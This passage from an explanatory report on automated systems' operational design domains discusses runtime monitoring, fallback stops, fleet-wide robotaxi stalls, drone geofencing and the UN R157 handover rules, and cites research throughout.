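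To respond in this way, a vehicle has to compare current conditions with its ODD, as the next section discusses. ISO explicitly leaves monitoring requirements out of its standard. Its draft does require the system to have the current values of its ODD attributes, so ISO leaves open only how to measure them. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that the method depends on the vehicle. A shuttle could have its own rain sensor or receive data from a weather radar, and during a trial a safety operator could look out of the window. These methods may give different estimates of the same rainfall. Two manufacturers can therefore write "up to 7.6 millimetres per hour" in the same format and build vehicles that stop in different weather.

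An ODD describes the conditions a system was designed for. It does not grant anyone a right. The shuttle's expression contains conditions, as a grant does, but it has no issuer, holder or end date. BSI warns that compliance with its specification cannot confer immunity from legal obligations. A city council buying a shuttle service may write its own ODD, but that ODD describes the product the council wants. Permission to use the street is a separate decision, and a public authority can attach conditions to it that are narrower than the ODD.

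### Can the list be complete?

The main objection to ODDs is that nobody can list every condition that matters. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) collected factors that developers should consider when they validate an automated vehicle. The road users they list include funeral processions, street dining, draft animals, endangered species and low-flying aircraft. They expected any such list to be incomplete, so they asked readers whether anything was missing and offered theirs as a starting point for a public master list.

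Some of the missing items are not physical. The proposed list, as summarized in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, includes traffic laws, social norms and the age of the map data. On some campuses, students expect every vehicle to give way to them wherever they cross, which a rain gauge or lane sensor would not detect.

Combinations make the problem worse. Twenty attributes with four possible values each produce about 1.1 trillion possible situations. Simulating a million of them a day would take roughly 3,000 years. Most combinations are harmless, but some are worse than their parts suggest. For example, BSI tells developers to consider heavy rain and strong wind together, though its taxonomy lists them separately.

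The standards bodies largely accept the objection. ISO's draft states that in practice an ODD will never cover everything a vehicle may meet, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. ASAM proposed a more modest goal in a concept paper that preceded OpenODD, where an ODD is complete if it places every attribute on a chosen list either inside or outside the ODD.

Relative completeness is useful because software can check it, and the check would expose gaps like the missing speed limit in the Capri example. But it can't catch an attribute that is missing from the list. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that an operating domain rests on what people understand about variation, and that developers then use it to shape data collection, testing and deployment. An oversight in the domain can therefore spread to all three. If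 nobody thought of standing water, nobody will collect pictures of it or test the shuttle in it, and the test results will show no problem with it.

### Deriving the domain from data

One response is to start from records of real operation instead of a list of limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. It treats each recorded situation as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, such as speed or altitude. Around each point, it places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls toward 0 with distance. The score of a new situation x combines the functions of all the recorded points:

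α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

The new situation is inside the derived ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

As a simplified example with one parameter, suppose the shuttle has made two recorded trips, in rain of 2 and 4 millimetres per hour, and each bell curve has a width (standard deviation) of 1. Rain of 3 millimetres is one width away from both records, so each contributes about 0.61. The combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. Rain of 7 millimetres is three widths from the nearer record and scores about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD includes rain of 3 millimetres per hour but not 7.

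In the real method, software calculates the widths from the spacing of the records. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of a held-back set of records falls outside the ODD. If developers also have examples of situations outside the ODD, the software shrinks the nearby curves until those examples score close to zero.

The researchers tested the method on two AI-based systems for avoiding collisions between aircraft: a vertical system that advises pilots to climb or descend, and a horizontal system that advises them to turn. The true ODDs were known, so the researchers could check the results. More than 99 percent of the test situations that the derived ODDs accepted were inside the true ODDs. But at the calibrated threshold, the method recognized only 59 percent of the situations inside the true ODD for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one. The recorded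 flights did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

The method's clearest advantage is in excluding combinations of conditions that were never recorded. A simpler method draws the tightest boundary without inward curves around all the records, but this can enclose gaps in the data. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region of the vertical system's data, the simpler method still accepted 55 percent of the test points there. Their method accepted 4 percent, and about half a percent once they supplied examples from the region as situations to exclude.

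It helps much less with missing attributes, because somebody still has to choose which parameters to record. If the shuttle does not measure water depth, its records cannot distinguish a flooded road from a dry one. The researchers also have not tested how well a derived ODD holds up when operating conditions later change.

A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the ODD unless somebody labels them. If staff have regularly sent the shuttle through a flooded underpass and nothing has gone wrong yet, the derived ODD would include the underpass even though nobody approved the practice. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert judgment and one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, which seems the right use for it.

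### What changes in a field

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adapts OpenODD to farm machines, which drive in order to till, spray and harvest. They usually travel at 20 kilometres per hour or less and can stop within a short distance, but a towed sprayer may be more than 48 metres wide. The machines also change their surroundings as they work.

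The framework therefore adds a category for the work process. It describes each change with a starting attribute, a trigger and an end attribute. For example, a stubble field becomes a cultivated field when a cultivator passes over it, and the crop's height falls from 70 to 20 centimetres when a cutter bar meets it. There is little need for this category in a road vehicle's ODD, because driving normally doesn't change the road. A farm machine's work can even take it outside its ODD, for instance by raising so much dust that its cameras can no longer see far enough.

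Felske and colleagues combine the two defaults for unlisted attributes. Anything not listed in the ODD is outside it, but listing an attribute includes everything under it unless a further rule narrows it. For example, "tractors" includes all tractors until somebody changes the entry to one model.

People writing an operational design domain (ODD) can find gaps by comparing it with short scenarios. One example starts with an ODD for an autonomous tractor that cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. A scenario in the foothills of the Austrian Alps leads to a slope limit of 10 percent. In another, snow has stopped falling but still covers the ground, so the revised ODD excludes snow-covered and frozen soil. A scenario with dense fog in Denmark leads to a limit on visibility and a reduction of the area from Europe to Germany, because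 collecting data on every European environment would be too much work.

This is a practical answer to part of the completeness objection, since a concrete story can bring to mind a condition that a list of attributes did not. Somebody still has to think of the story, though. The examples are also invented, and the researchers have not shown that the process finds the gaps that matter on a working farm.

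One of their revisions shows how little an ODD controls by itself. In a further scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. The imagined detection software might mistake anyone over two metres for a tree, so the team excludes people that tall from the ODD. The revised ODD accurately records what the tractor cannot do, but it does not keep tall people out of the field. The farmer would still need a fence, a supervisor or a better detector.

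## How does a machine tell that it is within its limits, and what does it do at the edge?

A machine such as the tractor needs a monitor to stay within its operational design domain (ODD). The monitor is software that compares current conditions with the ODD while the machine runs. The machine also needs a planned response for when conditions no longer fit the ODD.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

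A monitor repeatedly measures each attribute, estimates whether the machine is still inside its ODD, predicts whether it will soon leave, and triggers a response if needed. The machine may then continue in a reduced mode, hand over to a person, or stop.

The campus shuttle from the previous section may run in rain of up to 7.6 millimetres per hour. Suppose its gauge reads 6.9 and can be wrong by 1 in either direction. The true value lies between 5.9 and 7.9, so the rain may exceed the limit even though the reading doesn't. The manufacturer could set the alarm at 6.6, so that any reading below it means the rain is within the limit. The shuttle would then sometimes stop in rain that it could have handled.

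If the rain hovers around 6.6, a single threshold would make the shuttle stop and start every few seconds. A common remedy is two thresholds. The shuttle might stop at 6.6 and start again only when the reading falls below 5.5.

Prediction gives the shuttle time to choose where to stop. If the gauge reads 4 and is rising by 0.4 each minute, it will reach 6.6 in six and a half minutes. If the depot is four minutes away, the shuttle can get there with about two and a half minutes to spare. Weather radar and maps can help it predict further ahead, but it can't predict a burst water main.

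Checking each attribute against its own limit can also miss bad combinations, such as fog at dusk. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a confidence score instead, which they illustrate with a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to measurable causes, including fog, light and speed. These go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depends on its causes. During a drive, sensor readings fix some of the variables, and the network calculates the probability of the one of interest:

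P(q | e) = P(q and e) / P(e)

Here e is the evidence, such as fog and low light, and q is the claim that the detector is working properly. If 200 recorded minutes had both fog and low light, and the detector worked properly in 170 of them, the score would be 170/200, or 0.85.

Experts supply many of the initial probabilities, so a score can look more exact than the judgment behind it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software refine the ODD's boundaries from simulated drives, and some of the published rules look wrong. One excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, but another, for the same light and visibility, includes speeds above about 57 as long as the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain, the rules include high speeds when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and exclude them when visibility is better. A consistency check could find the conflict between the first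 two rules, but it would take someone who knows how fog affects driving to notice that the visibility condition is backwards.

### Can a camera recognize the limits?

A vehicle has to recognize road works and faded lane markings in images, because no gauge measures them, and training a separate detector for each attribute takes a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could recognize such attributes without special training. If they could, an engineer could add an attribute to the ODD by editing a list.

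The researchers collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts, from road signs and lane markings to weather and surface damage. They measured recall, the share of photographs in which a model named the right concept.

GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. When the model received all 232 concepts as a single list, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the job among five prompts, each written for an expert in one category, raised it to 0.59, and adding instructions to reason step by step raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36, and making it identify the type of road first lowered it to 0.22, because an early mistake led to errors in later answers.

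With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 0.73 overall, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller Molmo 0.45. No model was best at everything. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored highest on weather.

Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle to rely on the models alone, since a missed condition could let the system run where it should not. They recommend using the models for work that people can check, such as auditing a route before a vehicle drives it. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. However, the test was easier than real driving, because most of the photographs show daytime scenes and the researchers chose each one for showing its concept clearly. The best method also used about 24,000 tokens (units of text) of instructions per photograph, spread over five requests, which is a lot for a moving car.

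A second test, on street scenes with more common objects, also measured false detections. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98 percent of the objects, but 29 percent of its detections were false. GPT-4o found 92 percent, with 18 percent of its detections false. The researchers prefer GPT-4o for this task because a false detection can make a vehicle stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

### Inside the domain and still wrong

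A vehicle can be inside its ODD and still misread the scene. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three types according to the problem they look for:

- **ODD monitors** check the written operating conditions, such as position or weather.
- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors** look for inputs unlike the data used to train the model, such as an unusually bright image.
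- **Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors** examine the model's internal values or its output for signs that it is making a mistake.

The researchers built one monitor of each type for software that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay within a standard approach path. The OOD monitor measured four properties of the image, including brightness, and rejected extreme values. The OMS monitor compared values near the model's final layer with those recorded during correct detections.

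They then ran 2,212 synthetic images through the system. Without monitors, the software made an error on about 20 percent of them. The table gives each result as a percentage of all images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

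The three monitors mostly caught different errors, which supports combining them. Even together, they caught only about half of the errors, and they rejected correct results on 31 percent of all images, nearly two in five of all those the software got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

Some of these rejections are correct if the monitor's purpose is to enforce the ODD. When the aircraft is outside the approach path, the monitor should reject the image even if the software happens to find the runway, because nobody designed the system for that position. The experiment scores monitors by whether the model was correct, so these rejections count against the monitor.

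In a second experiment, the researchers added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. At the strongest brightness setting, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 40 percent that the software had read correctly. The share of errors a monitor catches is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

### How many alarms are false?

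Even a monitor that sounds accurate can raise many false alarms, because a vehicle normally spends most of its time inside its ODD. Suppose a vehicle is outside its ODD for 2 percent of its driving time. Its monitor raises an alarm during 95 percent of that time, and also during 1 percent of the time inside. Over 10,000 minutes of driving, these invented figures give the following result:

| Minutes | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
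|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Inside the ODD | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The alarm is false in 98 of the 288 minutes when it sounds, or about a third. The vehicle is outside the ODD in 10 of the 9,712 minutes without an alarm, or about 0.1 percent. Silence is therefore good evidence that the vehicle is within its limits, while an alarm is much weaker evidence that it has left them.

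The share of alarm time that is false rises as the vehicle leaves its ODD less often. If the vehicle spends only 0.2 percent of its time outside the ODD, the same monitor produces 19 minutes of true alarms and about 100 minutes of false ones, making about 84 percent of the alarm time false. A manufacturer that improves its vehicle and widens the ODD will therefore see a larger share of false alarms, even though the monitor is no worse.

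One way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and lower the catch rate only from 95 percent to about 90 percent. But low sun that causes a camera error in one frame will probably cause another in the next, so the real gain is smaller. Waiting for the second alarm also takes time the vehicle may need for braking.

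The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. If it made a separate stop for each of the 98 minutes with a false alarm, it would stop needlessly about once every 100 minutes. Slowing down for a minute would do little harm, but stopping in a busy lane could cause a crash.

### Slowing down, pulling over or stopping in the lane

The mildest response is degraded operation, in which the vehicle keeps driving but more slowly or with fewer functions, as the shuttle does when it slows in moderate rain. A level 3 system can instead ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. Otherwise, the vehicle has to come to a stable stop, called its minimal risk condition.

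SAE International's definition allows a vehicle to simply halt in its current path, leave the active lane, or drive back to a depot.

| Kind of stop | What the vehicle must still be able to do | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake and keep its course | Other drivers may hit it or swerve around it |
| At the shoulder | See beside and behind itself, steer and change lanes | Passengers may step out next to fast traffic |
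| At a safe place, such as a car park | Drive on, perhaps for several minutes | The fault may get worse on the way |

A manufacturer has to choose among these responses well before a fault occurs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that the hardware a vehicle needs after a fault depends on what it must do next. A vehicle that must keep driving needs more working parts than one that only has to stop.

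Their method also checks each direction around the vehicle separately. A car that loses its right-side sensor can still detect most objects around it, but it cannot safely cross to a shoulder on the right. Ferreira and Fallahi tested the method on an invented vehicle design, so their figures do not describe a real car, but the reasoning applies to real ones.

Stopping can put other people at risk, even though a stopped vehicle cannot run into anything. If a car passes every four seconds, a vehicle stopped in a live lane for ten minutes forces 150 drivers to notice and avoid it. It may also block an ambulance.

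The term "minimal risk condition" does not specify how low the remaining risk must be. If any halt counts, a manufacturer can meet the level 4 requirement with a vehicle that just stops wherever it has trouble. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, pointed out this ambiguity in an essay on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), and has since pressed SAE to add a minimum requirement to its definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a system may belong at level 3 instead of level 4 if it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

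A floor would also have difficulties, because a car that loses power to its steering may have no better option than to brake in its lane, even if a rule forbids it. The rule could, however, require the manufacturer to make such failures rare and to count them as failures when they occur.

The terminology may be changing. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted in April to United Nations talks on automated driving, uses the term "mitigated risk condition", a change Smith regards as unfortunate. The proposal also notes a gap in the draft rules: they would require a report when a system fails to reach the condition, but not when it reaches it in an unsafe place, and they do not define an unsafe place.

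### When a whole fleet stops

One robotaxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but many can stop at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped across the city.

The cars did have a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

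Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts treat this as the number of cars, including a hearing summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, which refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average.

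In January 2026, a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times.

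The designers had planned for a car meeting a dark junction, but not well enough for hundreds of cars meeting them on the same evening. An ODD lists conditions around one vehicle, and "traffic signals may be dark" does not specify how many signals are dark or how many other cars need help. Engineers who estimate the risk of a stop for one car and multiply it by the size of the fleet assume that the stops are independent, but a power cut makes them happen together. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company manages each car separately.

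Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in groups. It also began sending them information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. Fewer requests for confirmation should mean fewer needless stops, but the cars will make more mistakes if some of those requests were preventing them.

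Waymo's announcement does not show whether the cars did better or worse than a cautious human driver would have at each junction. The larger worry is an emergency in which people need the roads to escape. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stalled robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire.

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls about the blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, Reuters (2026) reported, and police blamed a "system failure".

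Many of the cars had not pulled over. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). GDN Online reported that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic. Police recorded no injuries.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, and that several drivers then ran into them from behind. This explanation is plausible but not an official finding. Baidu had still not published the cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

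If the commentary is right, the fallback worked as programmed but was poorly designed. A car that loses its data link still has cameras, brakes and steering, so it could usually drive to the side of the road. A mandatory Chinese standard, which 凤凰网 describes as complete in draft and awaiting approval in June 2026, would require an automated driving system to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with its own onboard system.

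China suspended new robotaxi authorizations for several months after the incident and lifted the suspension in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, operating in suburban districts with simpler roads and staying out of the crowded centre.

### Drawing the limit on a map

Apollo Go's restart used a geofence, a boundary in map coordinates that software uses to allow, warn about or block movement. Geofences are popular because checking a vehicle's position is easier than judging the conditions around it. The company does not have to build each car to recognize a crowded city centre if its software blocks trips there.

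A robotaxi's service area is a geofence that keeps the car inside it. The booking app rejects destinations outside the area, and the route planner excludes roads there. Geofences can also keep vehicles out of an area, such as the surroundings of a fire. Either kind can reflect a technical limit, a business decision or an order from a public authority. The polygon looks the same in each case, so the record should also state who drew it and who may change it.

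European Union rules require drones in several common classes to have "geo-awareness". Member states define geographical zones where they restrict flying and publish them in a common digital format. The drone's system must accept this data, warn the pilot of a possible breach, and give a warning when its positioning is too poor for geo-awareness to work.

The rules do not require the drone to stop at the line. A manufacturer may add that function if it does not make the flight less safe, and the pilot remains responsible either way. But class C6 drones, which are meant for certain flights beyond the pilot's sight, must be able to keep themselves within a volume of airspace that the operator has programmed.

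For more than a decade, the Chinese manufacturer DJI went further than US law required. Its software stopped drones in the United States from taking off in or entering zones around places such as major airports. An operator with a good reason to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the zone. On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its own US zones with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the former no-fly zones into warning zones, where a pilot can fly after reading the warning.

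DJI justified the change by noting that the FAA does not require manufacturers to build in such blocks and holds the operator responsible for complying with airspace rules. It added that most drones must now broadcast their identity and position, which helps the authorities find offenders. DJI had already made the same change in parts of Europe in 2024.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Losing it matters most for pilots who do not know the rules, since they are the least likely to understand a warning. The timing also drew criticism because a drone had damaged a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles four days earlier. DJI replied that it had planned the update months before.

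That collision is weak evidence for either side. It happened while the old system was still in place, and the blocks did not prevent it. The pilot later pleaded guilty to flying unsafely, and his lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed. But one failure does not show how many flights the blocks had stopped. Reports of drones near airports seldom identify the model, so it is hard to tell from them what difference the change has made.

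Neither of DJI's systems matched the operator's authority. The old one could block a police drone team that had FAA permission until DJI released the drone, while the new one lets a person with no permission dismiss the warning. A better enforcement point would check for a valid authorization and open the zone only for its holder. This seems technically feasible because the FAA already grants many airspace authorizations electronically, though it would need a plan for emergencies and for places without a data connection.

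### How far before the line?

A vehicle that starts to brake at the boundary will cross it. The distance d at which it must react has three parts:

d = e + v × t + v² / (2a)

Here e is the possible error in position, v is the speed, t is the delay before braking begins and a is the deceleration. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a position error of 3 metres, a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. It needs 3 metres for the error, 10 for the delay and about 67 for braking, so it must react about 80 metres before the line.

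Speed matters most, because the braking distance grows with its square:

| Speed (m/s) | Position error (m) | Delay (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | About 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 16.7 | About 25 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 66.7 | About 80 |
| 30 | 3 | 15 | 150 | About 168 |

On a slippery road where the vehicle can brake only half as hard, the distance at 20 metres per second rises from 80 to about 146 metres. A fixed buffer is too short in bad conditions or longer than necessary in good ones, so it is better for the software to recalculate the distance as speed and grip change.

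The buffer also takes up usable space. Suppose a drone with the same braking rate, delay and position error flies back and forth over a field 200 metres wide. At 20 metres per second, it has to start braking 80 metres from each edge, which leaves a 40-metre strip in the middle where it can hold that speed. At 5 metres per second, the strip is about 180 metres wide.

The formula guarantees only that the vehicle stops before the boundary, in whatever lane it occupies. To leave the road in an orderly way, the vehicle must react at the last exit or parking place, which may be kilometres before the boundary. A robotaxi company therefore does better to plan routes that never reach the boundary and to treat braking there as a last resort.

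### What a map leaves out

A geofence works well for limits that stay in one place, but road conditions inside it can change. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars had been stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in the city, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

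A company can add such events to a live map if it learns of them in time. It knows the date of a fireworks display months ahead, for example, and could close the area for the evening. It usually adds a flood only after receiving a report, perhaps from a stranded car. The problem grows as the service expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August 2026 and that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had no script.

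Position can be ambiguous. An elevated highway and the street below it share the same latitude and longitude, as do the floors of a parking garage, so a two-dimensional fence cannot permit one level and exclude another. Satellite positioning also often works poorly under elevated highways and inside garages. Height is similarly ambiguous for drones, which may measure it from the ground, sea level or the take-off point.

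Other limits depend on the state of the machine or its surroundings and can't be drawn on a map, such as "no faster than 15 in moderate rain" or "only while the right-hand sensor works". A map can show where a junction is, but the vehicle has to detect whether the signals are lit. Similarly, a fence drawn on the map around the courtyard behind the gate from the first section would not show whether the robot is carrying a resident's dinner or taking a shortcut.

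## Who can take over from a vehicle or overrule it, and can they do so in time?

When an automated vehicle encounters a situation that can't be resolved using its map and monitors, a person may have to decide what it does next. That person could be a driver in the vehicle, a worker looking through its cameras from another state, or a police officer standing in front of it. They have different powers over the vehicle, and all of them need time to understand the scene.

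### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a level 3 car must hand over to its driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the current one allows up to 130.

A handover begins with a transition demand, which is the system's request that the driver take over. It then proceeds as follows:

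1. **The system issues the demand.** For an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as road works or missing lane markings, it issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem.
2. **The car keeps driving.** It may slow down, but normally it may not stop yet. It also shuts off any film or game on its built-in displays.
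3. **The warning escalates** after four seconds at the latest.
4. **The car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre** if the driver still hasn't responded. It may do this no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, unless it has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.
5. **The car stops** with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must choose the place with the lowest risk it can reach, which may be its own lane if it cannot change lanes.

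After such a stop, the car is not allowed to move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start. The driver can take over before the stop by steering, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by deliberately pressing the off switch. These conditions make it harder to switch the system off by accident, for example by knocking a pedal.

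The clause sets a minimum of ten seconds but no maximum. *UN R157* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes amendments up to June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions a change to this interval.

For a planned event, the rules imply a minimum distance, which the stopping formula in the previous section gives if the position error is left out. With a delay of ten seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 361 metres during the delay and 163 metres while braking, so it needs about 524 metres. At 60 kilometres per hour it needs about 200 metres.

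An unplanned event may leave much less time. If the car detects road works 200 metres ahead at 130 kilometres per hour, it will reach them in five and a half seconds unless it slows down. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep managing every situation until the driver has taken over, including any that calls for emergency braking.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

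Researchers usually study handovers in a driving simulator. The automation drives while the participant reads or plays a game, a warning sounds, and the researchers time how long it takes the participant to start steering or braking. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 such studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, average take-over times were typically around three seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and they were faster in urgent situations and after practice. Times also tended to vary more from person to person when the average was longer.

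An average takeover time of three seconds is well under the ten-second limit, but it can hide drivers who need much longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of 100 drivers take 3 seconds and five take 15. The average is 3.6 seconds, the same as if all 100 drivers took 3.6 seconds and met the limit. Yet one driver in 20 is still not in control after ten seconds, and the car may start to stop on a motorway. With 1,000 handovers a day, that would mean up to 50 such stops.

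Simulator studies probably understate the problem. Participants know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen soon, whereas a commuter may have had months of uneventful trips. A driver can also respond quickly but badly, by grabbing the wheel before understanding the reason for the takeover request.

Regulation 157 requires the car to detect some drivers who would be slow to take over before it needs them to. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also keep checking for signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must give a warning, followed by a transition demand after 15 seconds at most.

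These limits add up if a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed two signs. The confirmation may take up to 30 seconds to lapse, followed by a warning of up to 15 seconds and a transition demand of at least ten. The car could therefore drive for 55 seconds with a sleeping driver before it starts to stop, covering about two kilometres at 130 kilometres per hour. That is tolerable only if the system can do all the driving in the meantime. The rule on built-in displays also has a gap, since the car cannot shut off a film on the driver's own phone.

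A broader regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, may soon apply. The United Nations (2026) sent a draft to its member countries in July. The draft will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries party to the agreement object within six months.

One proposal to change the handover rules, from October 2026 and summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the system release control gradually and let it take back full control if the driver isn't controlling the vehicle safely. If there were too little time for a handover, the vehicle would go straight to a minimal risk condition.

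Under this proposal, the machine could overrule the driver, which would help if a drowsy driver drifted toward the barrier. But the system may classify a driver's correct swerve around debris that its sensors missed as just as unsafe. The system has to detect hazards better than the driver in the cases where it intervenes, which is hard to show when it has just requested the driver's help.

### Advice or control from a distance

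A level 4 vehicle often has nobody inside who can take over, so companies provide help remotely. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates, while in remote assistance that person gives the vehicle information or advice and it keeps driving itself. A helper who draws a path on a screen is assisting, not driving, if the vehicle determines whether and when to follow it, because the vehicle is still performing the driving task.

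Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that the choice between the two should depend on the vehicle's ODD. They considered an automated truck that runs mainly on highways between two depots and went through its operating conditions in six layers.

| Layer | Example | Better form of help | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | A long stretch without lane markings | Remote driving | A person can drive the whole stretch |
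| Traffic infrastructure | A weigh station | Assistance is usually enough | The truck is stationary and the procedure is known |
| Temporary changes | Road works or a crash | Remote driving | A person can quickly make sense of an unusual layout |
| Moving objects | A car that cuts in | Usually neither | There is no time for a handover |
| Environment | Fog, or a forecast storm | Remote driving in fog, assistance for rerouting | One needs active driving, the other planning |
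| Communication | A weak mobile network | Assistance | Advice can survive a short delay |

The last row presents a problem for remote driving in all the other rows. A remote driver needs a fast, stable connection, so remote driving may be possible only in separate patches of a route, which Hans and Walter call "ODD-Islands". If there were road works in an area with poor reception, the vehicle would need a remote driver, but the driver would be unable to connect.

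Hans and Walter derived these results from one trucking example and ran no experiment. Hans also works for Vay, which sells remote driving. Their case against assistance rests largely on the assumption that a helper can contribute only after the vehicle has stopped. Waymo says its cars keep driving after they send a question and usually resolve the matter before anyone answers. If so, assistance interrupts traffic less than Hans and Walter suppose. Their point about long stretches still holds, because a helper who can only advise cannot get a vehicle along a road it is unable to drive.

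### What remote helpers may do

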